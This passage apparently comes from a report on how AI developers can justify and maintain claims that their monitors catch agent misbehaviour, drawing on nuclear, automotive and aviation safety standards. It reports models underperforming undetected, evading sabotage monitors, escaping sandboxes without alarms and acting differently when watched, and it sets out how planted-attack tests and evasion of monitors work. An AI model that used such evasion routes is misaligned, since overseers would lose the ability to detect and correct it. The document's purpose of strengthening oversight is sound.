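| Closes late | 300 | 90% | 270 |
| Leaks when closed | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 900 |

The diagnostic coverage is 900/1,000, or 90%.

Now suppose that the valve also jams under very high pressure, 250 times per billion hours, and that the diagnostics never detect it because they move the valve only at normal pressure. Nobody thought of this failure, so it isn't on the list. The true coverage is 900/1,250, or 72%, but the calculated figure is still 90%. If the unlisted failure occurred 9,000 times per billion hours, the true coverage would be 9%, and the calculated figure would still be 90%. The standard requires the analysis to include all possible dangerous failures, but the formula can't show whether the engineers have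 done so.

The figure also depends on the failure rates. If leaks were the most common failure, with a rate of 600, and failures to close were the rarest, with a rate of 100, the same diagnostics would have a coverage of only 72.5%. Manufacturers can estimate these rates from industry data on similar components, but AI developers have no comparable data for failure classes.

IEC 61508 also limits the coverage a company can claim for each diagnostic technique to 60% (the low band), 90% (medium) or 99% (high). To reach a higher band, the diagnostics generally have to detect a longer list of faults. If a company measures 97% with a technique in the medium band, the recommended maximum is still 90%. Like ONR's limits, the cap allows for the chance that the faults in the company's tests were easier to detect than real ones.

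For a resistor, a complete list of failures is realistic. It can break the circuit or short it, and a diagnostic may detect both, giving 100% coverage. The standard is more cautious about complex components such as processors. For both kinds of component, diagnostic coverage is part of the calculation for random hardware failures. Design mistakes, which every copy of a device shares, need other safeguards, such as careful specification and review. An AI agent's tendency to tamper with evaluations resembles a design mistake more than a worn component, so even a high diagnostic coverage figure would measure the wrong kind of failure.

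Developers could adopt two further conditions from the standard's calculation. A detected fault counts only if the system then operates safely, so a flag that nobody acts on would not count. And when a company supports its failure analysis with field data, those data must meet a stated confidence level of at least 70%, which is much more lenient than ONR's 95–99%.

### Road vehicles: how many miles are enough?

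The best-known calculation for self-driving cars comes from Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers caused or suffered 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If that rate is *p* and each mile counts as one independent test, the zero-event formula gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3.0}{1.09\times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

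Driving that far without a death would show only that the cars are no worse than human drivers, and even safer cars could easily fail the test. Cars with half the human death rate would have about a 22% chance of covering the distance without a death, and cars with a tenth of the human rate would have about a 74% chance. Estimating the human rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles.

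Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, asked how much evidence from before the road tests could reduce the distance. They used conservative Bayesian inference, which takes the least favourable prior compatible with the assessor's stated beliefs. Suppose the company aims for a death rate *ε*, 100 times lower than the human rate, and has confidence *θ* that it has reached this goal. In the worst case, the rate is *ε* if the company is right and just above the human rate if it is wrong. The distance needed for 95% confidence is then

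$$n \approx \frac{1}{p-\varepsilon}\,\ln\!\left(19\cdot\frac{1-\theta}{\theta}\right)$$

where 19 is the ratio of 95% to 5%. With 90% prior confidence, the cars need 69 million miles without a death. With 10%, they need 476 million, well above the RAND figure. At 50%, the formula gives 273 million, almost exactly the RAND figure.

The same formula works for a monitor. To show a miss rate below 1% when the goal is 0.01%, a developer who starts out 90% confident that the monitor meets the goal would need 76 tests without a miss, and one who starts out 10% confident would need 517. The number of tests therefore depends heavily on how much prior confidence the developer can justify. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that confidence on simple safety subsystems, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can verify without relying on machine learning. A developer whose only safeguard is another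 large language model has no equivalent source of confidence.

They also analysed 51 months of Waymo's test data, looking at how often a human driver had to take over. A falling rate of takeovers helps in planning tests, but does not prove that the cars are getting safer. As the software improves, drivers may trust it more, pay less attention and fail to intervene when they should. AI developers face the same ambiguity when a monitor raises fewer flags.

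### Road vehicles: scenarios nobody has listed

A car can be dangerous even when every part works as designed. For instance, its camera might fail to distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky. ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with such cases. It classifies driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The developer tests the known hazardous scenarios directly and must also reduce the risk from unknown ones to an acceptable level. To look for unknown ones, the developer uses methods such as long road trials and randomly generated simulations.

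Under the standard, the developer sets a target for how rarely the car may encounter an unknown hazard, and does not have to prove that none remain. If the target is one unknown hazardous event per 100,000 hours, about 300,000 hours of representative driving without such an event would support that rate with 95% confidence. The developer would not need to list the scenarios.

An AI developer could do the same by reading 300,000 randomly chosen agent tasks and looking for harmful behaviour outside its failure classes. If it found none, such behaviour would occur in at most about one task in 100,000. But near misses on the road are usually visible to a safety driver or in the recorded data, whereas sabotage in an agent's code may look like routine work. The method therefore gives much stronger evidence about unlisted accidents than about unlisted deception.

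UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case and independent assessment but sets no pass mark for performance. Developers must consider a long list of hazards and explain how they have dealt with them. They also need safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken while the product is in use that can show a claim in the safety case is false. For example, if a developer claims that its cars reliably track pedestrians, every recorded case of a car losing track of one counts as evidence against the claim, even if nobody was hurt.

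A suitable indicator for a monitor would be the number of failures it read and passed that were later discovered some other way. A count of zero would be weak evidence for the developer's claim, but a rising count could refute it long before a serious incident.

### Aviation: rigour instead of a probability

Aviation authorities require any failure condition that could destroy an aircraft to be extremely improbable, which usually means a probability of less than one in a billion per flight hour. Engineers calculate the hardware's contribution from component failure rates, but they assign no failure probability to the software. Software testing can't demonstrate rates that low, and DO-178C, the industry's guidance, says that no available method estimates software error rates reliably enough for this purpose.

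DO-178C, the aviation software standard, requires more work the worse a failure would be. Software whose failure could cause a crash has to meet 71 objectives, compared with 26 for software whose failure would have a minor effect. The objectives cover requirements, design, code, testing and change control, and for many of them, someone other than the author must check that they have been met.

For the most critical software, testers must show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a warning should sound if an aircraft is low and its wheels are up. Testers must show that the warning sounds when both conditions hold, and that it stays silent both when the aircraft is low with its wheels down and when the aircraft is high with its wheels up. To do this, they need readable code that lists the conditions. A large language model contains no such list, so a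 developer can't apply this requirement to an AI monitor's judgment, but could apply it to the conventional software that sends transcripts to the monitor.

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reports that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify that software meets its requirements. The aviation industry verifies software mostly through code review, static analysis (automatic checks of the code without running it) and testing. These methods are slow and expensive, but the industry knows how to use them.

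The software-related accidents have come from errors in the requirements, often because engineers had overlooked a hazard. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, a flight-control function repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft was close to stalling. The designers had not dealt properly with that sensor failure. An AI monitor could similarly follow its instructions perfectly and still miss a class of failure that the instructions omit.

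Bloomfield and Rushby also point out that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but never software by itself. A program's safety depends on the aircraft it runs on and the conditions in which that aircraft operates. By the same reasoning, a developer could not certify a monitor once and cite the result wherever the monitor runs. The evidence would have to cover the monitored agent, its tools and access, and the people who respond to flags.

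A record of rigorous development can support an AI monitor's measured detection rate but can't yet replace it. In aviation, such a record is persuasive because decades of flights link it to low accident rates, but nobody has shown that any particular way of building an AI monitor leads to a low miss rate.

### Nimrod: a safety case that missed the danger

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft designed in the 1960s, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that escaped fuel had probably ignited on a very hot air duct. The duct and the fuel system had been dangerously close together for decades.

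The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ, a defence technology company, as independent adviser. It was prepared for the Ministry of Defence, whose definition of a safety case AISI later used as its starting point for AI. The safety case should have identified the danger from the duct. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish".

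The main reason was that the people involved already believed the aircraft was safe, because it had flown successfully for some 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this, rather than as a search for hazards. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified", yet gave the ministry the impression that it had finished the job. The ministry's project team did not supervise the work properly, and QinetiQ approved it without checking it adequately. Haddon-Cave also blamed years of cuts and reorganisation, during which attention had shifted from safety to financial targets.

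In 2004 a hot-air duct had burst on another Nimrod, but the crew landed safely. Haddon-Cave considered the incident a missed opportunity to recognise the wider danger.

Thirty years of flying showed that this kind of fire was rare, but more such data would not have shown that the design was sound. The equivalent mistake with a monitor would be to start from a log with few incidents and write a safety case to explain it. Independent review helps only if the reviewer reads the evidence and can reject the case. Unresolved hazards also have to be easy to find. For example, a developer that had tested its monitor on 12 of 20 failure classes should list the other eight beside the detection rate rather than in an appendix.

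Haddon-Cave recommended shorter documents and suggested calling them "risk cases", so that their authors would not begin by assuming that the system was safe.

### Which precedents fit a monitor of a changing AI?

The numerical methods provide much weaker evidence when the AI can choose its behaviour to avoid the monitor, because nuclear tests sample demands in proportion to how often they occur, and road tests rely on future traffic resembling past traffic. The nuclear industry doesn't rely on failure probabilities for deliberate attacks. ONR's advice on cyber-attacks calls for restricted access, inventories of authorised software and simulated attacks, but doesn't set a probability that a system will resist an attack.

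The "design basis" that Bloomfield and Rushby describe is a better precedent for an adaptive opponent. In the nuclear industry, it is the set of worst-case conditions a plant must withstand, and banks apply the same idea to threats. A developer could likewise define an attacker, such as an agent that knows a monitor exists, has not seen the monitor's instructions, and gets one attempt. A red team with at least those advantages could then test the claim. A later model that had learned the monitor's instructions from its training data would fall outside the design basis, so the claim would not apply to it.

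Frequent retraining causes a different problem, because retraining the agent undermines the old test results even if the monitor stays the same, much as moving a protection system to a different reactor would. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a safety consultancy's report for ONR, considers systems that keep learning while in use. A company would have to show that every possible change in such a system's behaviour is safe, which Adelard expects to be infeasible in most cases, so it mostly assumes systems that stop learning before deployment. A frontier model usually doesn't learn between releases, so a developer can make a claim about one version of the monitor watching one version of the agent.

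Diagnostic coverage carries over to AI only as a way of organising evidence about listed classes of failure. It needs a complete list of failures and their rates, and AI developers have neither. *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), from the consultancy Adelard, warns that the likelihood of failures on unfamiliar inputs may be very hard to estimate and may change with further training. It adds that some AI failures are so plausible that conventional monitors can't distinguish them from correct behaviour.

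The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software, a group of nuclear regulators, says its positions still apply to machine learning. Those positions require that engineers can predict and verify how software will execute, which no developer can yet show for a large language model. A monitor built on one would therefore struggle to qualify as a reactor's main protection, and under ONR's guide it might be credited with no better than the default failure probability of 0.3.

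ONR chose 0.3 so that claims of around one in ten would clearly fall under its full requirements. It did not measure the number, so copying it would be a mistake. But the principle of giving an unproven system little credit, and more only when different kinds of evidence agree, would work for AI monitors as well. The ban on multiplying the figures for several weak systems to claim a strong one would also work, as would the duty to look for the cause of a fault before repairing it. None of these depends on failures being random or on the opponent staying the same.

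The preference for a simple second barrier also holds, as long as the barrier restricts what the agent can do and doesn't try to judge its intentions.

The nuclear industry is still at an early stage with AI. A trial that ONR (2026) ran with other regulators examined two machine-learning systems that analyse images or video. Adelard considers current AI standards too immature to be a solid basis for assessing deployed systems, and recommends developing methods for systems with limited control before attempting fully autonomous ones. Frontier AI developers already run agents with far more freedom than those limited systems have, so they will have to justify their monitors without a completed nuclear safety case to copy.

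## How long does a coverage claim hold, and who can check it?

AI developers release new models every few months and often adjust their monitors between releases. A coverage claim can therefore become false within months, even if the original test was done correctly.

### Changes that can void a claim

The most obvious change that can make a coverage claim out of date is a new model, which may fail in new ways or leave fewer clues when it fails in the old ones. OpenAI reports in the system card for GPT-6 Astra (the safety document that accompanies the release) that the model controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to write incriminating information there. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could underperform on tests without detection, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI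 admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as calling the decrease in monitorability "substantial". A developer would need a new test before claiming that a detection rate measured on Sol also holds for Astra.

Changing the monitor can also void a claim, even if the change is an improvement. Suppose a monitor scores transcripts from 0 to 100 and flags anything above 70. A newer model with the same prompt may rank transcripts more accurately but give lower scores overall, so the old threshold catches fewer failures. Cutting costs can have a similar effect. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* found that a weak monitor watching a strong agent does better with more computing time to reason. A team that reduces this time to save money will probably lower the detection rate, and may not think of the cut as a change to the monitor.

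New tools and uses change the mix of failures. Suppose a monitor flags 95% of failures in coding work and 60% of failures in web browsing. If 90% of failures occur in coding, the overall detection rate is 91.5%. The developer then gives its agents a better browser, and soon half the failures occur in web browsing. The overall rate drops to 77.5%, even though the model and the monitor haven't changed. A new use may also run on software that the monitor doesn't read.

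Training can change how a model reasons. If a grader marks down attempts whose chain of thought looks suspicious, the model can earn a higher reward by leaving out the suspicious text while continuing the behaviour. *Monitoring Monitorability* mentions a less direct pressure, length penalties, which reward a model for compressing its reasoning. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, had already warned that the ability to monitor reasoning may be fragile, and recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect it.

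Ordinary progress may be enough to weaken a coverage claim that relies on chain-of-thought monitoring. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* (2026) examines two abilities that make a model harder to monitor: solving problems without written reasoning, and controlling what the written reasoning contains. Models that predicted text better after initial training, and models with certain design changes, were better at solving problems without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could improve a model's control over its written reasoning. OpenAI calls these abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chain of thought. Better text prediction is a main aim of initial training, so a developer can't prevent this problem just by avoiding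 bad practices.

Changing a single setting can affect whether a coverage claim still holds. Models are generally easier to monitor when they reason at greater length, so an engineer who lowers an agent's reasoning effort to cut costs also gives the monitor less to read.

### OpenAI's measure of monitorability

To notice such changes, a developer needs a measure it can compare across models. *Monitoring Monitorability* defines monitorability as how accurately a monitor can predict a specified property of an agent's actions, such as whether they are harmful. Monitorability depends on both the agent and the monitor. For example, an agent that reasons honestly in French is unmonitorable for a monitor that cannot process French.

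The OpenAI researchers measure it as the product of two rates:

$$\text{g-mean}^2=\text{TPR}\times\text{TNR}$$

The true positive rate (TPR) is the detection rate. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of harmless cases that the monitor does not flag. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25.

The researchers rejected the more familiar F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct, because it depends on how common failures are. If a monitor flags 99% of failures and leaves 99% of other cases unflagged, its F1 is 0.99 when half of the cases are failures, but only about 0.17 when one case in 1,000 is. The product of the two rates is 0.98 either way. When comparing models, F1 would make a better-behaved model look harder to monitor because it fails less often.

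However, the product can be the same for two monitors that differ in ways that matter to a safety case. A monitor with a detection rate of 80% and a true negative rate of 99% scores 0.79, and so does one with the two figures reversed. The first misses one failure in five, while the second misses only one in 100 but would raise about 40,000 false alarms a day at a company with 200,000 daily sessions. The product is useful for following a trend, but a coverage claim should give both rates.

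The hardest part is knowing the right answer in each test, and the researchers use three kinds of test to get it:

- An intervention test changes one thing in the agent's instructions. For example, the researchers tell a model that it won't be deployed if it shows advanced knowledge of cybersecurity. If its answers get worse, the monitor should find the reason in what the model wrote.
- A process test uses problems with few possible solutions, such as a maths problem that requires one of a small number of theorems. If the model gets the answer right, the monitor looks for the theorem.
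- An outcome-property test creates a situation in which the result reveals what happened. If a coding task is impossible but the agent's code passes every check, the agent must have tampered with something.

In tests run in late 2025, most frontier models were fairly, though not perfectly, monitorable. Reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability at the scale used then. Asking the agent follow-up questions and letting the monitor read the reasoning behind its answers improved monitorability in many settings. A developer could also improve it by replacing a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons longer. The smaller model would have similar ability but use more compute.

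### What AISI found a year later

In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, in *Loss of Oversight*, assessed how the ability to oversee AI was likely to change, drawing on 25 interviews with experts. AISI then tracked several of the relevant properties in its tests of unreleased models. In December, Taylor and colleagues reported that many of them were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the results:

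| Property | Earlier models | Recent models |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest maths problems solved without written working, by the time a strong student would need | About 6 minutes at most | About 40 minutes (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Attempts to leave a weakly protected sandbox that succeed without an alarm | Under 15% | 45% (Claude Mythos 5.2), 32% (a model codenamed DERWENT) |
| Leaving specified content out of the reasoning when told to | Less able | More able, but rarely throughout tens of thousands of words |

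A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach. AISI found that models sometimes perform differently when someone is monitoring them.

The first result weakens Schulz's chain-of-thought argument, which depends on the model needing written reasoning to cause serious harm. Astra can do much more without written reasoning than earlier models could. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a separate test on a wider range of tasks. It estimates that, without written reasoning, Astra succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person probably 15 to 40 minutes, though the true figure could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour. But planning sabotage differs from solving a maths problem because it may take many steps and depend on what the agent finds along the way.

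An attempt counts toward the sandbox figure of 45% only if the model both escapes and avoids an alarm, so the figure would rise if models became better at escaping, even if the monitor missed the same share of attempts. The monitor also saw only the model's actions, and one that read its reasoning might have caught more. AISI tested Mythos 5.2 before release with its safeguards off, and the model still refused in 64% of runs across all its tests. The 45% excludes those refusals. If the model refused equally often in this sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of runs there. A control argument can't rely on such refusals because it assumes that the model may try to escape.

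Some of the evidence is more encouraging. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. DERWENT, the newest model that AISI tested, escaped unnoticed less often than Mythos 5.2. The testers gave the instruction to omit content, and AISI has no figures on how often models omit content in ordinary use. OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra hides messages in its chain of thought.

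In its early work on monitorability, METR (2026) found that more capable models were better both at monitoring and at completing secret side tasks. When GPT-5 was the agent, access to its reasoning raised the monitors' catch rates by more than 50 percentage points. The effect was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5, perhaps partly because METR could see only summaries of its reasoning. AISI thinks monitoring is still useful but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

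A coverage claim can outlast its evidence, as one of METR's own conclusions shows. The METR researcher who red-teamed Anthropic's monitors from inside the company disabled or fooled them with modest effort. In its June progress report, METR (2026) argued that current models would still find this very hard, because the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. This argument assumes that a model has to write its plans down where a monitor can read them. That was reasonable for the models of the time, but someone would need to check it again for a model like Astra.

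### Giving a claim an expiry condition

A developer can state in advance which measurements would end a claim. For each assumption, it names an indicator, a threshold and what it must do if the indicator crosses the threshold. A claim that a monitor catches at least 95% of one failure class might carry these conditions (the thresholds are invented):

| Assumption | Indicator | Threshold | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
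| Serious harm requires written reasoning | Length of tasks the model can do without it | 10 minutes of skilled human work | Withdraw any argument that depends on it |
| The monitor is the one tested | Record of its model, prompt, threshold and reasoning time | Any change | Repeat the full test |
| The agents' work resembles the tests | Share of sessions using tools absent from the tests | 5% | Test the new uses |
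| The detection rate hasn't fallen | 100 new planted attacks a month | 6 misses | Withdraw the claim until a full retest |

The monthly test in the last row is good at detecting large increases in the miss rate. If the true miss rate is 2%, the monitor has only about a 1.5% chance of six or more misses in a month, so the developer would rarely withdraw a good claim. If the miss rate jumps to 10%, the next test has a 94% chance of revealing it. A rise to 6%, just above what the claim allows, is harder to detect. One test has a 56% chance of revealing it, and three tests have a 91% chance. These figures hold only if the attacks are independent, so the developer has to keep inventing new ones.

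The monthly test supplements the original, larger test, because a month without an alarm is not enough to prove the claim anew. For 100 attacks to support a 5% limit on the miss rate on their own, the monitor could miss no more than one, and a monitor with a 2% miss rate would fail that standard about 60% of the time.

An expiry date based on past trends would be much less reliable. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers who estimated Astra's ability without written reasoning had made a median forecast that models could pass seven minutes by 2028, and they expected about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. A developer that relied on this forecast might have let a claim with a ten-minute threshold stand until 2028, but a single new model would have made it false within months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists sudden changes with scale among the limitations of its risk assessment.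 The developer should therefore measure such indicators for each new model before its staff start using it. A fixed date is still useful as a backstop in case somebody changes the system without recording it.

Some documents already limit how far a claim extends. Anthropic argued in its 2025 pilot report on sabotage that its conclusion also applied to future models within a stated scope, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR also ties its reviews to particular versions of a report. In its review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) committed to publishing an updated review if the public version of the report changed in ways that materially affected its opinion.

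Withdrawing a claim must also have consequences. If the claim was the reason for letting agents work on a sensitive computing cluster, the agents should lose that access until the monitor passes a retest. This gives the company a reason to avoid withdrawing the claim, and the same company usually measures the indicators.

### What an outside reviewer can see

An outside reviewer can reduce this conflict of interest, but only if its access is good enough. Three pieces of METR's work on Anthropic in autumn 2026 had very different terms:

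| Work | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, September | Ten business days of API access for capability tests | Could review and edit the summary |
| Review of the misalignment section of the August Risk Report, October | Anthropic's internal report alone | Could veto the review or redact any of it |
| Work on AI-accelerated research, November | A private version of the Risk Report and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had |

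METR approved the final text of the September summary. METR (2026) states that the evaluation was not meant to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds or to assess the model's alignment. Citing the evaluation to support a claim about monitoring would therefore be a mistake.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the October review as relatively lightweight. METR made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback without altering any conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarized that METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that risk is low. A reviewer who sees only the report can point out a weak inference, a missing number or an undefined denominator, but can't discover that a classifier described in the report is switched off.

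Careful reading can still find errors. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, from February, using some non-public material, and found that the company had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but only because of other evidence, and judged the evidence in the report inadequate. Published tests may likewise fail to support a coverage claim even if the monitor is as good as the developer believes.

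In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants evaluators to see the information and publish their conclusions. The company aims for evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture.

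Deeper access had already proved useful for checking Anthropic's statements. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and added that the speedup might plausibly exceed two. Only someone who had read both could notice the difference in confidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

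Preparing for an outside check can itself reveal errors, which is how Anthropic found its fourth case of unauthorised access.

### Conditions for embedded evaluators

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (GovAI, September 2026) recommends that embedded assessments cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls and permissions for those agents, and the alignment of the models. It also recommends that the assessments run continuously, that evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly, and that developers set up clear ways to escalate a concern. Continuous assessment is especially important for a claim that can expire, because an evaluator who visits only once a year, in March, would take almost a year to detect a monitor that stopped working in April.

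More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which sets five conditions:

- Evaluators must be independent, keep full editorial control and accept no payment that depends on their findings.
- Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree with each other or with staff.
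- Evaluators must be open about their methods, findings and terms. They need direct contact with the company's board, and any redactions must be time-limited and protect specified interests, such as security, privacy or critical intellectual property.
- Companies must not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and the evaluators' funding must be secure even then.
- Evaluators need the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, with exceptions for customers' sensitive data.

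The rule on redactions may be the hardest to satisfy. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table describing the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The forum's conditions permit redactions that protect critical intellectual property, so a company could perhaps meet those conditions while hiding most of the evidence, at least for a time.

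Some earlier terms were less restrictive. Participants in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot involving several companies, had no right to approve the industry-level publication. But METR cautions that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states a further objection in its title, and asks how to make the results of such access useful. An evaluator could spend months inside a company, read everything and still have no measurement of what its monitors catch. In METR's November work, for example, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained uncertain how to combine it.

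An evaluator with access could test a coverage claim fairly directly. It could choose 5,000 calls at random from the records of the servers that run the models, then look for each one in the monitor's logs. If none were missing, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of calls that never reached the monitor would be 0.06%. To test detection, the evaluator could plant its own attacks without telling the monitoring team when or where, and record how many reach a person and how long that takes. It could also choose the attacks for the monthly test, so that the developer couldn't make them gradually easier. None of this requires publishing the attacks or the developer's training methods, so the evaluator could probably release the main numbers without long redactions.

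### What SB 53 means for an overstated claim

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) also gives the state a role. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, SB 53 relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and it empowers government bodies to verify the companies' claims.

As enacted in 2025, SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. It also forbids developers with annual revenue above $500 million to make such statements about whether they follow their published safety frameworks. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for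 a violation by one of these large developers.

The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, including a model evading its developer's control. A claim that monitors would catch a model copying itself out of the company could therefore fall under the law, but an exaggerated detection rate for minor cheating on coding tasks probably would not.

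The exception requires a statement to be both in good faith and reasonable, and an overstated coverage claim could meet one requirement without the other. Suppose a company sincerely states that its biological-weapons classifiers run on all traffic, but one setting has switched them off for contractors. The company acted in good faith, but whether the statement was reasonable might depend on whether anyone had compared the number of exchanges with the number of classifier runs. A correct figure can also mislead. A company could have a problem if it presents 99.9% as the monitored share of all its models' activity when that figure describes only internal coding agents.

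Expiry conditions could help a developer defend an honest mistake, because they show that it stated the limits of its claim and kept checking them. Ignoring them would weaken its defense. The developer would struggle to argue that it was reasonable to repeat last year's detection rate, for example, if its own monthly test had already crossed the threshold for withdrawing the claim. The financial threat is small, though, because a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company above the $500 million revenue threshold. Withdrawing the claim could cost much more if an important deployment depended on it.

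## How should a coverage claim be written?

An outside evaluator can test a coverage claim only if its wording makes clear what would count against it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising the whole evaluation around safety claims that the developer states and the evaluators try to verify or falsify.

### Claims that an evaluator could refute

monika_j and Hobbhahn apply this approach to monitoring in a set of six claims. The list opens with coverage, capability and trust. Trust matters because developers often build monitors from their own internal models. The proposal leaves out sandboxes and blocking. It asks whether anyone would notice an agent subverting a monitor, and whether the developer would disclose the incident appropriately.

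The monitoring claims build on four wider claims about subversion from Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026). Subversion means a model's attempts to undermine its developer's methods of aligning and controlling it or its successors. The table lists the claims about coverage, capability and trust, then the four wider claims, with examples of evidence that could support or refute each.

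| Claim | Supporting evidence | Refuting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors run in all internal deployment contexts | Calls drawn at random from the model servers all appear in the monitors' logs | One context without a monitor |
| Monitors would detect a rogue internal deployment, such as an AI running inside the company without authorisation | Monitors flag rogue deployments that testers stage without warning | A staged deployment that nobody notices |
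| The monitors are trusted | A monitor flags sabotage as often in copies of itself as in other models | It passes actions by a copy of itself that it flags in other models |
| Training did not reward subversion | A search of highly rewarded attempts finds no subversion | A task that gave a higher reward for disabling a safety check |
| The model has no tendency to subvert | Strong tests and red-teaming produce no attempts | An attempt that testers can reproduce |
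| No model attempted subversion in internal use | No confirmed attempts, and a known catch rate | One confirmed attempt |
| Subversive reasoning would not go undetected | Monitors find planted plans in the chain of thought | Sabotage by a model whose reasoning looked innocent |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a planned trial of this approach. Six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI examining the four wider claims, and may publicly explain the limits of their work.

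An investigator can refute a claim containing "all" or "never" with one counterexample, but no finite test can establish it. A developer whose monitor is imperfect needs a claim about a rate instead.

### Rewriting "our monitor catches 95% of sabotage"

Suppose that Norbury, an invented developer, has the sentence below in its draft safety case. The figure in it comes from a test in which Norbury's offline monitor flagged 114 of 120 planted attacks.

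The word "sabotage" is too broad. In all 120 attacks, an agent altered evaluation code or results to make a new model look safer. No agent planted a backdoor or held back effort on safety research, so the claim can cover only tampering with evaluations. The claim also has to name the model, the cluster and the threshold, because the agents were all coding agents running one model on Norbury's internal cluster, and the monitor flagged any session with a suspicion score above 70 out of 100.

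The source of the attacks matters at least as much as their number. AISI found that a monitor OpenAI had previously run in production missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers generated them (details in Davies, 2026, *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*). With attackers trained by reinforcement learning, the miss rate ranged from 0.5% to 20.8% as the amount of optimisation varied. At the best optimisation level found for each method, the monitor missed 6.4% of attacks from optimised prompts and 23.0% of those made by editing transcripts. The testers developed all the attacks against other monitors, so an attacker who could practise on this one might do better.

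Norbury's attacks came from a prompted model that had practised against a substitute monitor. Norbury has no results for attackers trained by reinforcement learning, so its claim should exclude them. Davies says a developer also needs a separate "legitimacy argument" for why its test attacks are informative about real use, and considers making a convincing one an open problem.

Finally, the claim should define "catches", which could mean only that the monitor raised a flag. For Norbury's safety case, an attack is caught when the on-call engineer receives a correct report within four hours.

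### Four lower bounds and their product

Norbury sent the 120 attacks through its whole pipeline, mixed with ordinary traffic. It decided in advance to calculate a lower bound for each stage. The table shows these bounds rounded down.

| Stage | Evidence | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor reads the activity | It reads 99% of activity, and Norbury assumes that tampering is at most five times as frequent in the rest | 95% |
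| The monitor flags the attack | 114 of 120 | 90% |
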